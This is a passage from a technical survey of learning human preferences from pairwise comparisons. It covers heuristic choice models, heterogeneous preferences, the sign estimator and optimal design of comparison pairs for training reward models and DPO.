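Both examples are a problem because the question leaves out the other decision. If the researcher asked who should get the first good when Ben gets the second, and then who should get it when Ann does, the answers would differ and reveal the concern for equality. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to describe their priorities, then using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. This would help with the second example but not the first, because comparisons that leave the rest of the rule open contain no information about a priority that cancels completely.

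### Counting advantages

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) models several shortcuts that people reported using in the kidney interviews. One is tallying, which means choosing the option that more features favour. With two features, tallying gives a tie in every trade-off. With three features, it always produces an answer if the options differ on every feature, but it ignores the features' weights and the sizes of the differences.

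The table compares tallying with two weighted sums of accuracy, brevity and courtesy.

| Feature difference | Tallying | Weights (1, 1, 1) | Weights (2, 1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, −1) | First | First | First |
| (1, −1, 0) | Tie | Tie | First |
| (1, −1, −1) | Second | Second | Tie |
| (3, −1, −1) | Second | First | First |

Tallying and weighted addition always agree on which option is better in a dominance pair. If every feature is coded as yes or no, tallying is the same as adding up equal weights, so no pair can distinguish tallying from equal-weight addition. Separating them requires trade-offs in which the options differ by more on some features than on others.

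Three such pairs, with feature differences (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3), can separate tallying from weighted addition with any positive weights. Tallying selects the second option in all three. The differences add up to (1, 1, 1), so the utility gaps add up to the sum of the weights, which is positive. At least one gap must therefore be positive, and weighted addition selects the first option in that pair.

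Another set of three pairs rules out every utility function, linear or not. Let A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3). A beats B on accuracy and courtesy, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and courtesy. A judge who tallies therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function can produce this cycle.

If the noise is the same for every pair, dominance pairs can also help distinguish tallying from weighted addition. Tallying predicts the same majority at (1, 1, 1) as at (3, 3, 3), whereas weighted addition predicts a larger majority at (3, 3, 3).

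### When different models predict equally well

Cousins and colleagues derive their model from axioms about choice probabilities. The first three are that presentation order does not matter, that the probability of A beating C depends only on the probabilities of A beating B and B beating C, and that for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a rival that the option beats with that probability. Together they imply that each option has a utility and that one link function turns utility gaps into probabilities.

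Under the fourth axiom, the effect of changing two features depends only on the effects of changing each one alone, so utility is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A fifth axiom, which can replace the fourth, allows certain features to change how the others affect utility. If we keep the fourth axiom and also assume that each function is linear and that choice probability is a logistic function of the difference in utility, we get the model with log-odds w·δ.

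Tallying breaks the second axiom. In the example with the circle, A beats B and B beats C by two features to one, but A loses to C. With the options (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2), the first beats the second and the second beats the third, again by two features to one, but the first also beats the third. The probabilities for the first two pairs are therefore the same in both examples, while the probability for the third pair differs.

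In the two-stage model, people first edit each feature and then add up the edited values. For example, they may care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. The differences between two patients' features are then not enough to predict a choice, because going from no dependents to one matters and going from one to two does not. If a survey compared only patients with no dependents and patients with two, the analyst could not tell whether people edit this way or give each dependent the same weight.

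Cousins and colleagues fitted their model to kidney allocation choices from two earlier studies. After cleaning, 15 people in the first study had given about 383 answers each, and 40 people in the second about 330 each. The researchers also simulated five people who followed known shortcuts. They fitted each person separately on 70% of the answers and tested the predictions on the rest, with these average accuracies:

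| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For real people, these accuracies give almost no reason to prefer the two-stage model to logistic regression, and the same is true of the participant the paper examines most closely. Under the two-stage model, this person appears to have ignored past crimes, cared mainly whether a patient had any dependents, and considered life expectancy only for patients without dependents. The model's accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for logistic regression. With about 115 test answers per person, that is a difference of two or three.

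Models can be similarly accurate without being similar, partly because many test pairs cannot distinguish them. All models in which each feature always counts in one direction make the same prediction for dominance pairs, or at worst predict a tie. The first study had four features with three values each, so about 37% of its pairs were dominance pairs if the scenarios were uniformly random, as intended. In the second study the share was about 23%.

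Models can also agree on most trade-offs. For example, an equally weighted sum of three features predicts a tallier's choice in about 84% of random pairs if the feature differences are independent and normally distributed. Two models can have similar accuracy even when only one of them can represent a person's rule. One simulated person gave one point for any dependents and another point for a wait of more than six years, among other things. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds and had an accuracy of 0.76, while logistic regression could not represent them but still reached 0.74. The two-stage model did better than logistic regression and the neural network for every simulated person except the one who only tallied. It is flexible, but it still adds up values feature by feature.

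A test limited to pairs on which the fitted models disagree would be more informative. For example, the researchers could ask the participant above to choose between two patients who each have one dependent and differ only in life expectancy. The two-stage model predicts that the participant will be close to indifferent. Logistic regression gives life expectancy the same weight in every pair, so it predicts a preference for the patient who would gain more years, unless that weight is near zero.

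### Reward, attention and defaults

People can also miss a difference that would matter to them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by splitting the log-odds of a choice into three parts:

log-odds = default + attention × reward gap

The reward gap is the difference in value that the person would see after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or greater, that measures how much of this difference gets through. The default is a pull towards one option for some other reason, such as its position or format. All three can vary from pair to pair. If people choose the first answer 73.1% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and each of these explanations fits exactly:

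| Explanation | Reward gap | Attention | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first answer is slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first answer is much better, but this is hard to notice | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The first answer is worse, but people lean towards it anyway | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults. Any rewards for the options and any attention level for each pair will fit every choice probability if the pair's default is set to the observed log-odds minus the attention times the reward gap. More answers therefore cannot rule out any of these combinations.

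Without defaults, attention is the reciprocal of the noise size. If attention is never zero, majorities still identify the better option in each pair, even when the noise varies freely between pairs. They no longer do so once defaults are included, as the last row of the table shows.

If the defaults are zero and attention is the same in every pair, the choices determine the rewards up to a constant and a scale. Constant attention is not enough to determine them without some restriction on the defaults. Suppose each answer has a fixed appeal, from a confident tone for example, and the default for a pair is the difference in appeal. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, but its scores combine reward with appeal. If A has a reward 1 higher than B but an appeal 2 lower, the model ranks B above A, and the error can't be detected from the choices. A default that depends only on position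 is easier to remove, by showing people each pair in both orders and averaging the two log-odds in favour of the same answer.

Attention may also depend on the sign pattern. Suppose there are no defaults, and attention is 1 in dominance pairs, where the better answer is easy to spot, and 0.2 in trade-offs. If the true weights are (2, 1), a survey of dominance pairs would recover them exactly. Those weights imply that 73.1% of people would choose the more accurate answer at (1, −1), but the true share would be 55%.

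Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In an example by Xing, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People barely notice A's advantages, so A beats B only about 60% of the time, and C equally often. The difference between B and C is obvious, so B beats C 88% of the time. When the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores above A because it beats C so often, even though A has the higher reward and wins most of their direct comparisons.

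These log-odds do not add up along the chain from A to B to C, as a Bradley–Terry model requires, so the analyst can detect the failure. Xing looked for the same failure in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Among 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was circular, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side. Pooling different people and prompts can also produce circular variation, so the result is evidence against a single score for each model but does not show that attention is the cause.

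Measurements other than the choice itself, such as response time, may help to separate a small difference from one that people failed to notice. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gap. The effect of the gap on the log-odds varied sixfold between people. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. The experiment tested perception, and people may take longer over a preference for other reasons, including conflict.

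## What can comparisons reveal about a group that disagrees?

The models so far use one set of weights, either for one person or for a group whose members share it. Suppose instead that a group contains two types of people in equal numbers. One type has weights of (2, 1) on accuracy and brevity, the other has (1, 2), and everyone's choices are noise-free. In a dominance pair, everyone chooses the better answer. At (1, −1), the first type prefers the more accurate answer by 1 and the second type prefers the briefer one by 1, so the group splits evenly. A survey without trade-off pairs would therefore show no disagreement.

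Not every trade-off reveals the disagreement either. In pairs of the form (1, −t), the types disagree only when t is between 0.5 and 2, so everyone gives the same answer at (1, −3). If the survey covers every positive t, the share of people who choose the more accurate answer equals the share whose ratio w₁/w₂ is greater than t. These shares give the whole distribution of ratios, but not how strongly anyone feels. If the first type's weights were (20, 10), every answer would stay the same, but the group's average weights would change from (1.5, 1.5) to (10.5, 6).

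With logistic noise of size 1, the disagreement slightly affects choices on dominance pairs. At (2, 1), the two types choose the better answer 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, an average of 98.77%. If everyone had weights of (1.5, 1.5), the figure would be 98.90%. It would take about 50,000 answers to tell these two percentages apart. An analyst who ignores the disagreement and fits a single Bradley–Terry model to (1, 1) and (2, 1) gets weights of about (1.38, 1.62). This model predicts that 44% of people will choose the more accurate answer at (1, −1), but the true share is 50%.

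### Fitting one model to everyone

Collecting more kinds of pairs does not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that when feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a pooled Bradley–Terry model recovers weights proportional to a weighted average of people's own weights. Each person counts in proportion to the average variance of their answers. If someone chooses one side with probability p, the variance of that answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and about 0.01 at 99%. The pooled model therefore gives less influence to people with firm preferences.

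Suppose two equally common types have weights on accuracy and brevity of (2, 1) and (3, 6), and the two feature differences are independent with variance 1. The average weights are (2.5, 3.5), so brevity should have 1.4 times the weight of accuracy. But in the pooled model, each member of the second type counts only about 0.41 times as much as a member of the first, so brevity gets just 1.07 times the weight of accuracy.

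Calling this a mistake assumes that large weights reflect strong preferences, although they can also come from unusually consistent answers.

In the worst case, the pooled model favours the option with the lower average value. Suppose 70% of people value answer A more than answer B by 1, while 30% value B more than A by 10. On average, B is better by 2.3. But A wins 51.2% of the comparisons, so the pooled model scores A slightly higher. No other method could do better with these data, because a group in which everyone preferred A by 0.05 would produce the same percentage. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

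The same paper shows that DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others in the pool. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers people see. Suppose 60% of people have weights (2, 1), 40% have weights (1, 2), and everyone chooses without noise. Let A = (3, 0), B = (1, 3) and C = (1, 2). The first type ranks them A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A. If people compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and ranks first. If the survey also includes C, and all three pairs are equally common, A still wins 60% of its comparisons but B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B then ranks first, although nobody's opinion of A and B has changed.

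### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which applies the maximum score estimator to a mixed group. It finds the weights that predict the most choices correctly. They prove that it recovers the direction of the group's average weights under two main conditions.

The first condition is that tastes are symmetric, meaning that for any way of differing from the average, the opposite difference is equally common. The majority then always favours the option with the higher average utility. To see why, let w̄ be the average weights and take a pair with w̄·δ = 0. For every person with a utility gap of e, another has a gap of −e. They choose the first option with probabilities F(e) and 1 − F(e), which average 50%. If w̄·δ rises above zero while everyone's deviation from it stays the same, each person becomes more likely to choose the first option, so it wins a majority.

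The second condition is that the feature differences vary continuously and cover some neighbourhood of zero. Here, disagreement acts like noise with a median of zero, so the earlier results about dominance pairs and trade-off patterns also apply to the average weights.

Individual noise is also necessary. In the noise-free example at the start of this section, the group splits evenly for every t between 0.5 and 2, so the majorities do not identify the average ratio of 1. With logistic noise, the split is even only at t = 1.

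Even with symmetry, the pooled Bradley–Terry model can get the average weights wrong. Aouad and colleagues give the example of two equally common types with weights of (2, −1) and (0, 1), which average (1, 0). With independent standard normal feature differences, the pooled model gives the second feature about 0.23 times the weight of the first, while the sign estimator correctly gives it zero weight.

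When tastes are not symmetric, the sign estimator can be wrong too. In the 70/30 example, it also favours A. Or suppose that 60% of people have weights of (2, 1) and 40% have (1, 2), so that the average ratio is 1.14. With logistic noise of size 1, the majority changes sides at t = 1.17, close to the average ratio. Multiplying everyone's weights by five would leave the average ratio the same but move the change to t = 1.68. The error grows because the noise is now too small, relative to the weights, to reduce the difference between the groups much.

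Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted weights for each persona, averaged them and treated the result as the truth. Compared with the pooled model, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and reduced disagreement with the population's average preference from 12% to 8%. The personas' tastes did not satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method tolerates some asymmetry.

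An error of 41° is still large. If the feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, an error of that size would reverse 41/180, or 23%, of preferences. The lower figure of 8% implies that most of the error is in directions where these pairs rarely differ. Pairs from another source might differ more in those directions and expose more of the error.

A later version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method again predicted preferences more accurately than the standard one. Those tests can't check the average weights directly, since nobody knows the true average for real people.

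Response times may help when tastes are asymmetric. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes a drift-diffusion model, in which people answer once their accumulated evidence reaches a boundary. Strong preferences lead to quicker answers, so the 30% who greatly prefer B would tend to respond faster than the others. The paper shows that choices and response times are enough to estimate the average preference of an anonymous group. But it assumes that everyone has the same boundary, whereas more cautious people need more evidence before they answer.

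### Preferences that go together

Besides the average preference, an analyst may want to know which preferences tend to occur together. If people who like one detailed answer usually like another, a person's past choices help predict their next one. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a probit model in which the utilities of all the options follow a joint normal distribution across people. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same set of pairwise choice probabilities.

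In the simplest case, all the mean utilities are equal, and every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. More generally, a model of three options has five parameters: two differences between means and three variances of utility differences. The overall scale is arbitrary, which leaves four unknowns, but the comparisons provide only three pairwise probabilities.

Asking people to choose the best of three options reveals more. Suppose A, B and C have equal means and variances, and compare three possible correlations between the utilities of A and B, with C independent of both:

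| Correlation between A and B | Every pair | A best of three | B best of three | C best of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50–50 | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Almost 1 | 50–50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

When A and B appeal to the same people, they split those people's votes, and C wins more often.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices determine all the means and correlations, apart from the scale and anything added equally to every option's utility. The probability that someone ranks A above B above C equals the probability that B beats C minus the probability that B is the best of the three. Pairwise and three-way choices together therefore give the probabilities of all six rankings. The pairwise probabilities determine each mean difference relative to its spread, and the ranking probabilities then determine the correlations between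 those differences. Overlapping triples put the results for all the options on one scale.

In one simulation with equal means and strong correlations, the researchers predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. A model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while one trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time. The benefit was modest in data on sushi, jokes and films, where the options differed widely in average popularity. For sushi, when everyone had ranked every option, accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for a logit model that ignores correlations.

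Pairs can reveal some of this information when options share features. The impossibility proof gives each option its own free utility. Suppose instead that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that people's weights are normally distributed, and that each choice also contains normal noise with a variance of 1. If the utility gap for a pair with feature differences (1, −1) has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 across people, 76% choose the first option. Doubling both differences doubles the mean but quadruples the variance between people, so the share rises only to 81%. If everyone had the same weights, the same doubling would raise a 76% share to 92%. This calculation requires knowing the noise curve, as does recovering weights from dominance pairs.

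### What an even split can mean

An even split can occur without disagreement between people. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) separate three possible causes: lasting disagreement between people, passing noise in each person's answers, and people who would have said "neither" if the survey had allowed it. "Neither" covers ties, refusals and indecision within one person. In their model, they assume that people who mean "neither" toss a fair coin when the survey forces them to choose.

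Each cause alone can produce a 50–50 split:

| What people are like | Different people give different answers | The same person changes their answer | People answer "neither" when allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has a preference, but it varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either option | 50% | 50% | 100% |

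For the general result, let a person's lean be their probability of truly preferring the first option minus their probability of truly preferring the second. Let μ be the average lean, V the variance of the lean between people and N the share of "neither" answers. Anonymous forced choices determine μ, because the first option wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. Saravanan and colleagues prove that V and N can then take any non-negative values that satisfy

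N ≤ 1 − |μ| and V ≤ 1 − N − μ².

If the first option wins 70% of the time, μ is 0.4. The share of "neither" answers could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, and V could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. More anonymous answers would not narrow these ranges, so an analyst cannot use such answers to decide whether to average out the disagreement, build separate models for different people, or ask a better question.

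Asking the same person twice reveals the lasting part of the disagreement. If the two answers are independent apart from the person's lean, V is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. For the types (2, 1) and (1, 2), with logistic noise and the pair (1, −1), two random people disagree 50% of the time and one person gives different answers 39.3% of the time, so V is about 0.21. At the dominance pair (1, 1), both types have the same choice probability, so V is zero and repeating the question doesn't make up for missing trade-off pairs.

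An option to abstain reveals N directly, but not V. The two changes together determine μ, V and N. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this only in simulations that follow their assumptions. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make passing noise look like lasting disagreement. And if people who mean "neither" tend to pick whichever answer comes first, instead of choosing as if by a fair coin, even the estimate of μ can be wrong.

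Two answers from the same person can be useful even if the questions differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses such pairs of answers in an approximate correction to DPO that brings its objective closer to the average reward.

### Labels for single answers

Another approach is to ask whether each answer is good enough by itself. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which an answer's utility has a mean r and a standard deviation s, both of which can differ between answers. The first answer beats the second with probability

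Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the normal curve. Because the size of the noise is unknown, comparisons again can't determine the level or scale of the rewards.

Two absolute standards, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", fix both. Let the standards be utilities of 0 and 1, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which the normal curve equals the shares of people who say that an answer meets each one. Then z₁ = r/s and z₂ = (r − 1)/s, which gives

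s = 1 / (z₁ − z₂) and r = s × z₁.

Suppose that 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both 1. If 69% call another answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so r is still 1 but s is 2. People would split evenly between the two answers in a direct comparison, but their opinions of the second vary twice as much.

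The solution requires everyone to apply the same two standards. If some people are stricter, the differences in strictness add to the apparent spread in utility. The model also treats the utilities of two answers as independent. An analyst who has both kinds of data can check this when the means differ. For example, if two answers have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the first should win 76% of comparisons if their utilities are independent. A share of 84% would imply a correlation of 0.5.

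Fang, Han and colleagues tested their method on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. With training data from one of them, MultiPref, accuracy on the test set RewardBench was 72% for a Bradley–Terry model and 73% for the model with a variable spread. Adding absolute labels raised the variable-spread model's accuracy to between 78% and 82%. But these labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from people, so some of the improvement may come from what those models had already learned about good answers. Giving the Bradley–Terry model the same labels would help to show how much.

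### Identifying the types

Sometimes the analyst wants each type's weights and share of the population. Two types with d features have 2d + 1 unknowns, so even with a known noise curve, anonymous choices must cover at least that many distinct feature differences. With two features, the minimum is five, compared with two for a single type.

The types are harder to recover when each option has a free score. With four options and two types of people, there are seven unknowns: three score differences for each type and the share of people in the first type. Four options form only six pairs, so pairwise choices can't determine all seven unknowns. A full ranking of four options can come out in 24 ways, which gives 23 independent probabilities.

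Zhao and colleagues study mixtures of the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. They prove that if a mixture is identifiable with free scores, it is also identifiable with features, provided that the feature differences satisfy the rank condition and some people rank all the options. With four or more options, this result covers mixtures of two types for almost all parameter values, although the labels of the types remain arbitrary. For three or more types, they describe the question as open even without features.

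In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) likewise find that binary comparisons are not enough to identify hidden types in their setting, but that richer answers such as rankings can be. They then train a single language model for all the types to minimize the largest regret of any type.

The analyst must also decide how many types to look for. In the experiment with 200 personas, each simulated user answered five questions, and Aouad and colleagues fitted mixtures using the record of which user gave each answer. Two types gave a better estimate of the average weights than one, but three and five types did worse than two, perhaps because each type then had fewer answers. The sign estimator was more accurate than all of these mixtures, although it did not use that record.

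## How should pairs be chosen so that the model can be recovered?

A label is one person's answer to one pair. A design can identify the weights in principle but still require far more labels than anyone can afford. With a fixed budget, the analyst needs pairs whose answers provide as much information as possible about the weights, as measured by Fisher information.

### How much one answer reveals

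Let y be 1 if a person chooses the first option and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of the first choice under the logistic model. The log-likelihood of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). On the logistic curve, p rises at the rate p(1 − p) as the utility gap grows, so the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights simplifies to (y − p)δ. At the true weights this slope averages zero, and its covariance matrix is the Fisher information:

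I = p(1 − p) δδᵀ

The information from independent answers adds up. In large samples, the inverse of the total is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

The matrix δδᵀ shows which combination of weights the answer informs, and it grows with the square of the feature difference. When δ = (1, −1), the answer is informative only about w₁ − w₂. The other factor, p(1 − p), is the variance of the answer. It is 0.25 when people split evenly, 0.197 when 73.1% agree and under 0.007 when 99.3% do. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

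### Two designs with 100 labels

Suppose the weights are (2, 1) and the analyst wants to estimate w₁ − w₂, which determines the preference on the trade-off (1, −1). One design collects 50 labels on each of the dominance pairs (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the other collects 50 on each of (1, 1) and (1, −1).

In the first design, the estimated log-odds have a variance of 1/(50 × 0.0452) = 0.443 at (1, 1) and 1/(50 × 0.00665) = 3.01 at (2, 1). Since (1, −1) equals 2 × (2, 1) − 3 × (1, 1), the estimate of w₁ − w₂ has a variance of 4 × 3.01 + 9 × 0.443 = 16.0 and a standard error of about 4.0. The second design estimates w₁ − w₂ directly, as the log-odds at (1, −1), with a variance of 1/(50 × 0.197) = 0.102 and a standard error of about 0.32.

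The first design would need about 157 times as many labels to match the second, or 15,700 instead of 100. The extrapolation accounts for a factor of 13, because 2² + 3² = 13, and the lopsided answers account for the remaining factor of about 12.

Even the figure of 4.0 makes the first design look better than it is, because the figure relies on a large-sample approximation. People pick the worse answer so rarely that, with 50 labels on each pair, only about a quarter of such surveys give a finite estimate.

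### D-optimal design

A model with several weights has several standard errors, so a designer needs a single number to optimize. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix, which in large samples minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the weights. A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the variances of the estimated weights, and G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of a prediction.

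| 50 labels at each of | Standard error of w₁ | Standard error of w₂ | Standard error of w₁ − w₂ | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 1.86 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 89 |
| (3, −4) and (2, −5) | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2,529 |

If differences are whole numbers of up to five points, no even split between two kinds of pair beats the last row, although (3, −5) with (1, −4) does equally well. In each of the last row's pairs, one response is much more accurate and the other is much briefer. These large differences make δδᵀ large, but they nearly cancel in utility, leaving gaps of 2 and −1, so the choice is still hard to predict. In a dominance pair, large differences make the choice easy to predict because they all favor the same response.

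Exact ties alone would not be enough to recover the weights. They all satisfy w·δ = 0, so their difference vectors span at most d − 1 dimensions and leave the scale of the weights undetermined. If we multiply all the weights by c, the information about c is p(1 − p)(w·δ)², which is largest at a gap |w·δ| of about 2.4, where the better option wins 92% of the time. So near-ties are best for learning the ratios of the weights, and moderately clear choices are best for learning their scale.

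Entropy sampling, a popular shortcut, ignores this and picks the pairs whose predicted probabilities are closest to 50%. Shen, Sun and Ton compared it with seven other selection rules for training reward models, using two datasets and three language models. They used the last layer of a neural network as the features. D-optimal selection and a variant that also accounts for past labels performed best and were the most stable. But the labels came from existing reward models, so the experiment could not test whether people would have struggled to label the selected pairs.

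### Designing without knowing the weights

Choosing the best pairs requires knowing the weights, which the comparisons are meant to estimate. The pairs in the last row of the table were chosen knowing that the weights were (2, 1). If the weights were really (1, 2), the utility gaps for those pairs would be −5 and −8, and the standard error of w₁ − w₂ would be 1.33 instead of 0.19. The design with (1, 1) and (1, −1) would still give 0.32.

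A two-stage survey avoids this problem. The first stage spreads some labels over many sign patterns to estimate the weights roughly. The second stage treats those estimates as true and chooses the remaining pairs to maximize the combined information from both stages. An adaptive survey repeats the second stage after every batch of labels. Shen, Sun and Ton tried batches of 125 to 1,000 labels and found that small batches with frequent retraining worked better for their D-optimal methods.

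Sometimes the analyst must send all the pairs to annotators at once. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study this case for DPO. They generate many answers to each prompt, then choose which pairs to label by using the model's parameters before DPO training as a guess at the ideal ones. They prove that the resulting design is nearly optimal if the guess is close enough. In simulations, it did almost as well as a design based on the true parameters. On a real dataset of 160,800 pairs, training on 50% or 60% of the pairs, selected this way, produced answers that GPT-4.1 preferred more often than those produced by training on an arbitrary subset of the same size.

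Their criterion leaves out p(1 − p), which their bounds absorb into a constant. This omission makes little difference when all the rewards are close together, as in some of their simulations. But in the running example, p(1 − p) is 30 times larger at (1, −1) than at (2, 1).

Another approach averages over everything the analyst still considers possible. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a paper on teaching robots what people want, scores a question by its expected information gain. This is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights. Suppose the analyst considers weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally likely:

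| Feature difference | First option wins if w = (2, 1) | First option wins if w = (1, 2) | Expected information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| (1, 1) | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| (1, −1) | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| (3, −3) | 95% | 5% | 0.72 bits |

The analyst's prediction is 50% for the first, third and fourth pairs, so entropy sampling ranks them equally. Expected information is highest for (3, −3), where the analyst is unsure of the answer but the person is not. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes an earlier method that sometimes gave people two almost indistinguishable robot movements to choose between, because it accounted only for the robot's uncertainty.

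Easy questions of this kind run out as the analyst learns more. Once the plausible weights are all close together, the expected information is roughly ½ p(1 − p) δᵀVδ nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), where V is the covariance matrix of the remaining uncertainty. The best questions are then much closer choices for the person too.

The best design also depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the aim is to predict majorities, uncertainty about a pair matters less when its utility gap is large, so *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) divides the uncertainty by the gap. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for the best k of n options. The only mistakes that matter are those between an option inside the top k and one outside it. With ten options and k = 3, 21 of the 45 pairs are of this kind. Their method uses the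 answers to estimate which of these pairs are easiest to confuse and chooses comparisons accordingly. As the permitted error rate approaches zero, no other method needs fewer comparisons on average.

### People may answer near-ties differently

The case for near-ties assumes that people answer them by the same rule as other pairs. This assumption can fail badly under the model of conflict described earlier. With weights of (2, 1) and a conflict threshold of 0.25, a person is conflicted when the net evidence is less, in absolute value, than a quarter of the total. The net evidence is 2 out of a total of 10 at (3, −4), and −1 out of 9 at (2, −5). The person is therefore conflicted in both pairs of the design with the largest determinant.

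If conflicted people toss a coin, both pairs split evenly, and the analyst concludes that 3w₁ − 4w₂ = 0 and 2w₁ − 5w₂ = 0, so both weights must be zero. If they fall back on accuracy instead, the more accurate answer always wins and no finite estimate exists. The design with (1, 1) and (1, −1) avoids both problems because the person has a clear preference in both pairs.

A compromise is to use clear trade-offs with opposite outcomes. Accuracy wins at (1, −1) and brevity wins at (1, −4), and in both pairs the net evidence is a third of the total. Fifty labels at each pair give a determinant of 464, five times that of the design with (1, 1) and (1, −1). Allowing "undecided" as an answer also helps if the model can represent it.

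Close pairs may be even less useful when people can report ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) considers the simpler task of finding which of two language models people prefer, and argues that accounting for ties can only lower the information per judgement. An estimate of the required sample size that ignores ties is therefore a lower bound.

Adaptive selection can also favour pairs whose label errors are in the same direction. Suppose a language model judges the pairs, and its log-odds are too high by 1 for half of them and too low by 1 for the rest. In a random sample the errors average zero. If the selection rule favours the first half, most of the labels are biased in the same direction. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns that, for this reason, a judge calibrated on ordinary pairs may be miscalibrated on selected ones.

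Using every label on the pairs that are most informative under an assumed model is also risky. The design with the largest determinant uses only two kinds of pair, which two weights can always fit perfectly, so it cannot reveal a wrong noise curve or a person who doesn't weigh features at all. Using some labels on other sign patterns makes the estimates slightly less precise if the model is right, but gives the analyst a chance to find out if it is wrong.

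### Passive and active learning

Ge and colleagues call learning passive when the pairs come from a source outside the learner's control, and active when the learner can construct any pair. A passive learner can predict noise-free answers without recovering the weights, as in the earlier case of the dominance pairs.

Active learning solves this problem. If the weights are scaled to sum to one and a is the weight of accuracy (2/3 in the running example), a pair with δ = (1 − m, −m) has a utility gap of a(1 − m) − (1 − a)m = a − m, so a noise-free answer shows whether a is above m. The first question uses m = 0.5, and the person chooses the more accurate answer. The second uses 0.75, and the person chooses the briefer one. The third uses 0.625. Each question halves the range that could contain a, so after ten questions the range is 1/1,024 wide. With random values of m, it would take about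 2,000 questions on average to narrow the range that much.

Every question in this search presents a trade-off. With d features, Ge and colleagues run one such search for each of d − 1 dimensions. The number of questions grows as d log(√d/ε), where ε is the allowed distance between the estimated and true weights.

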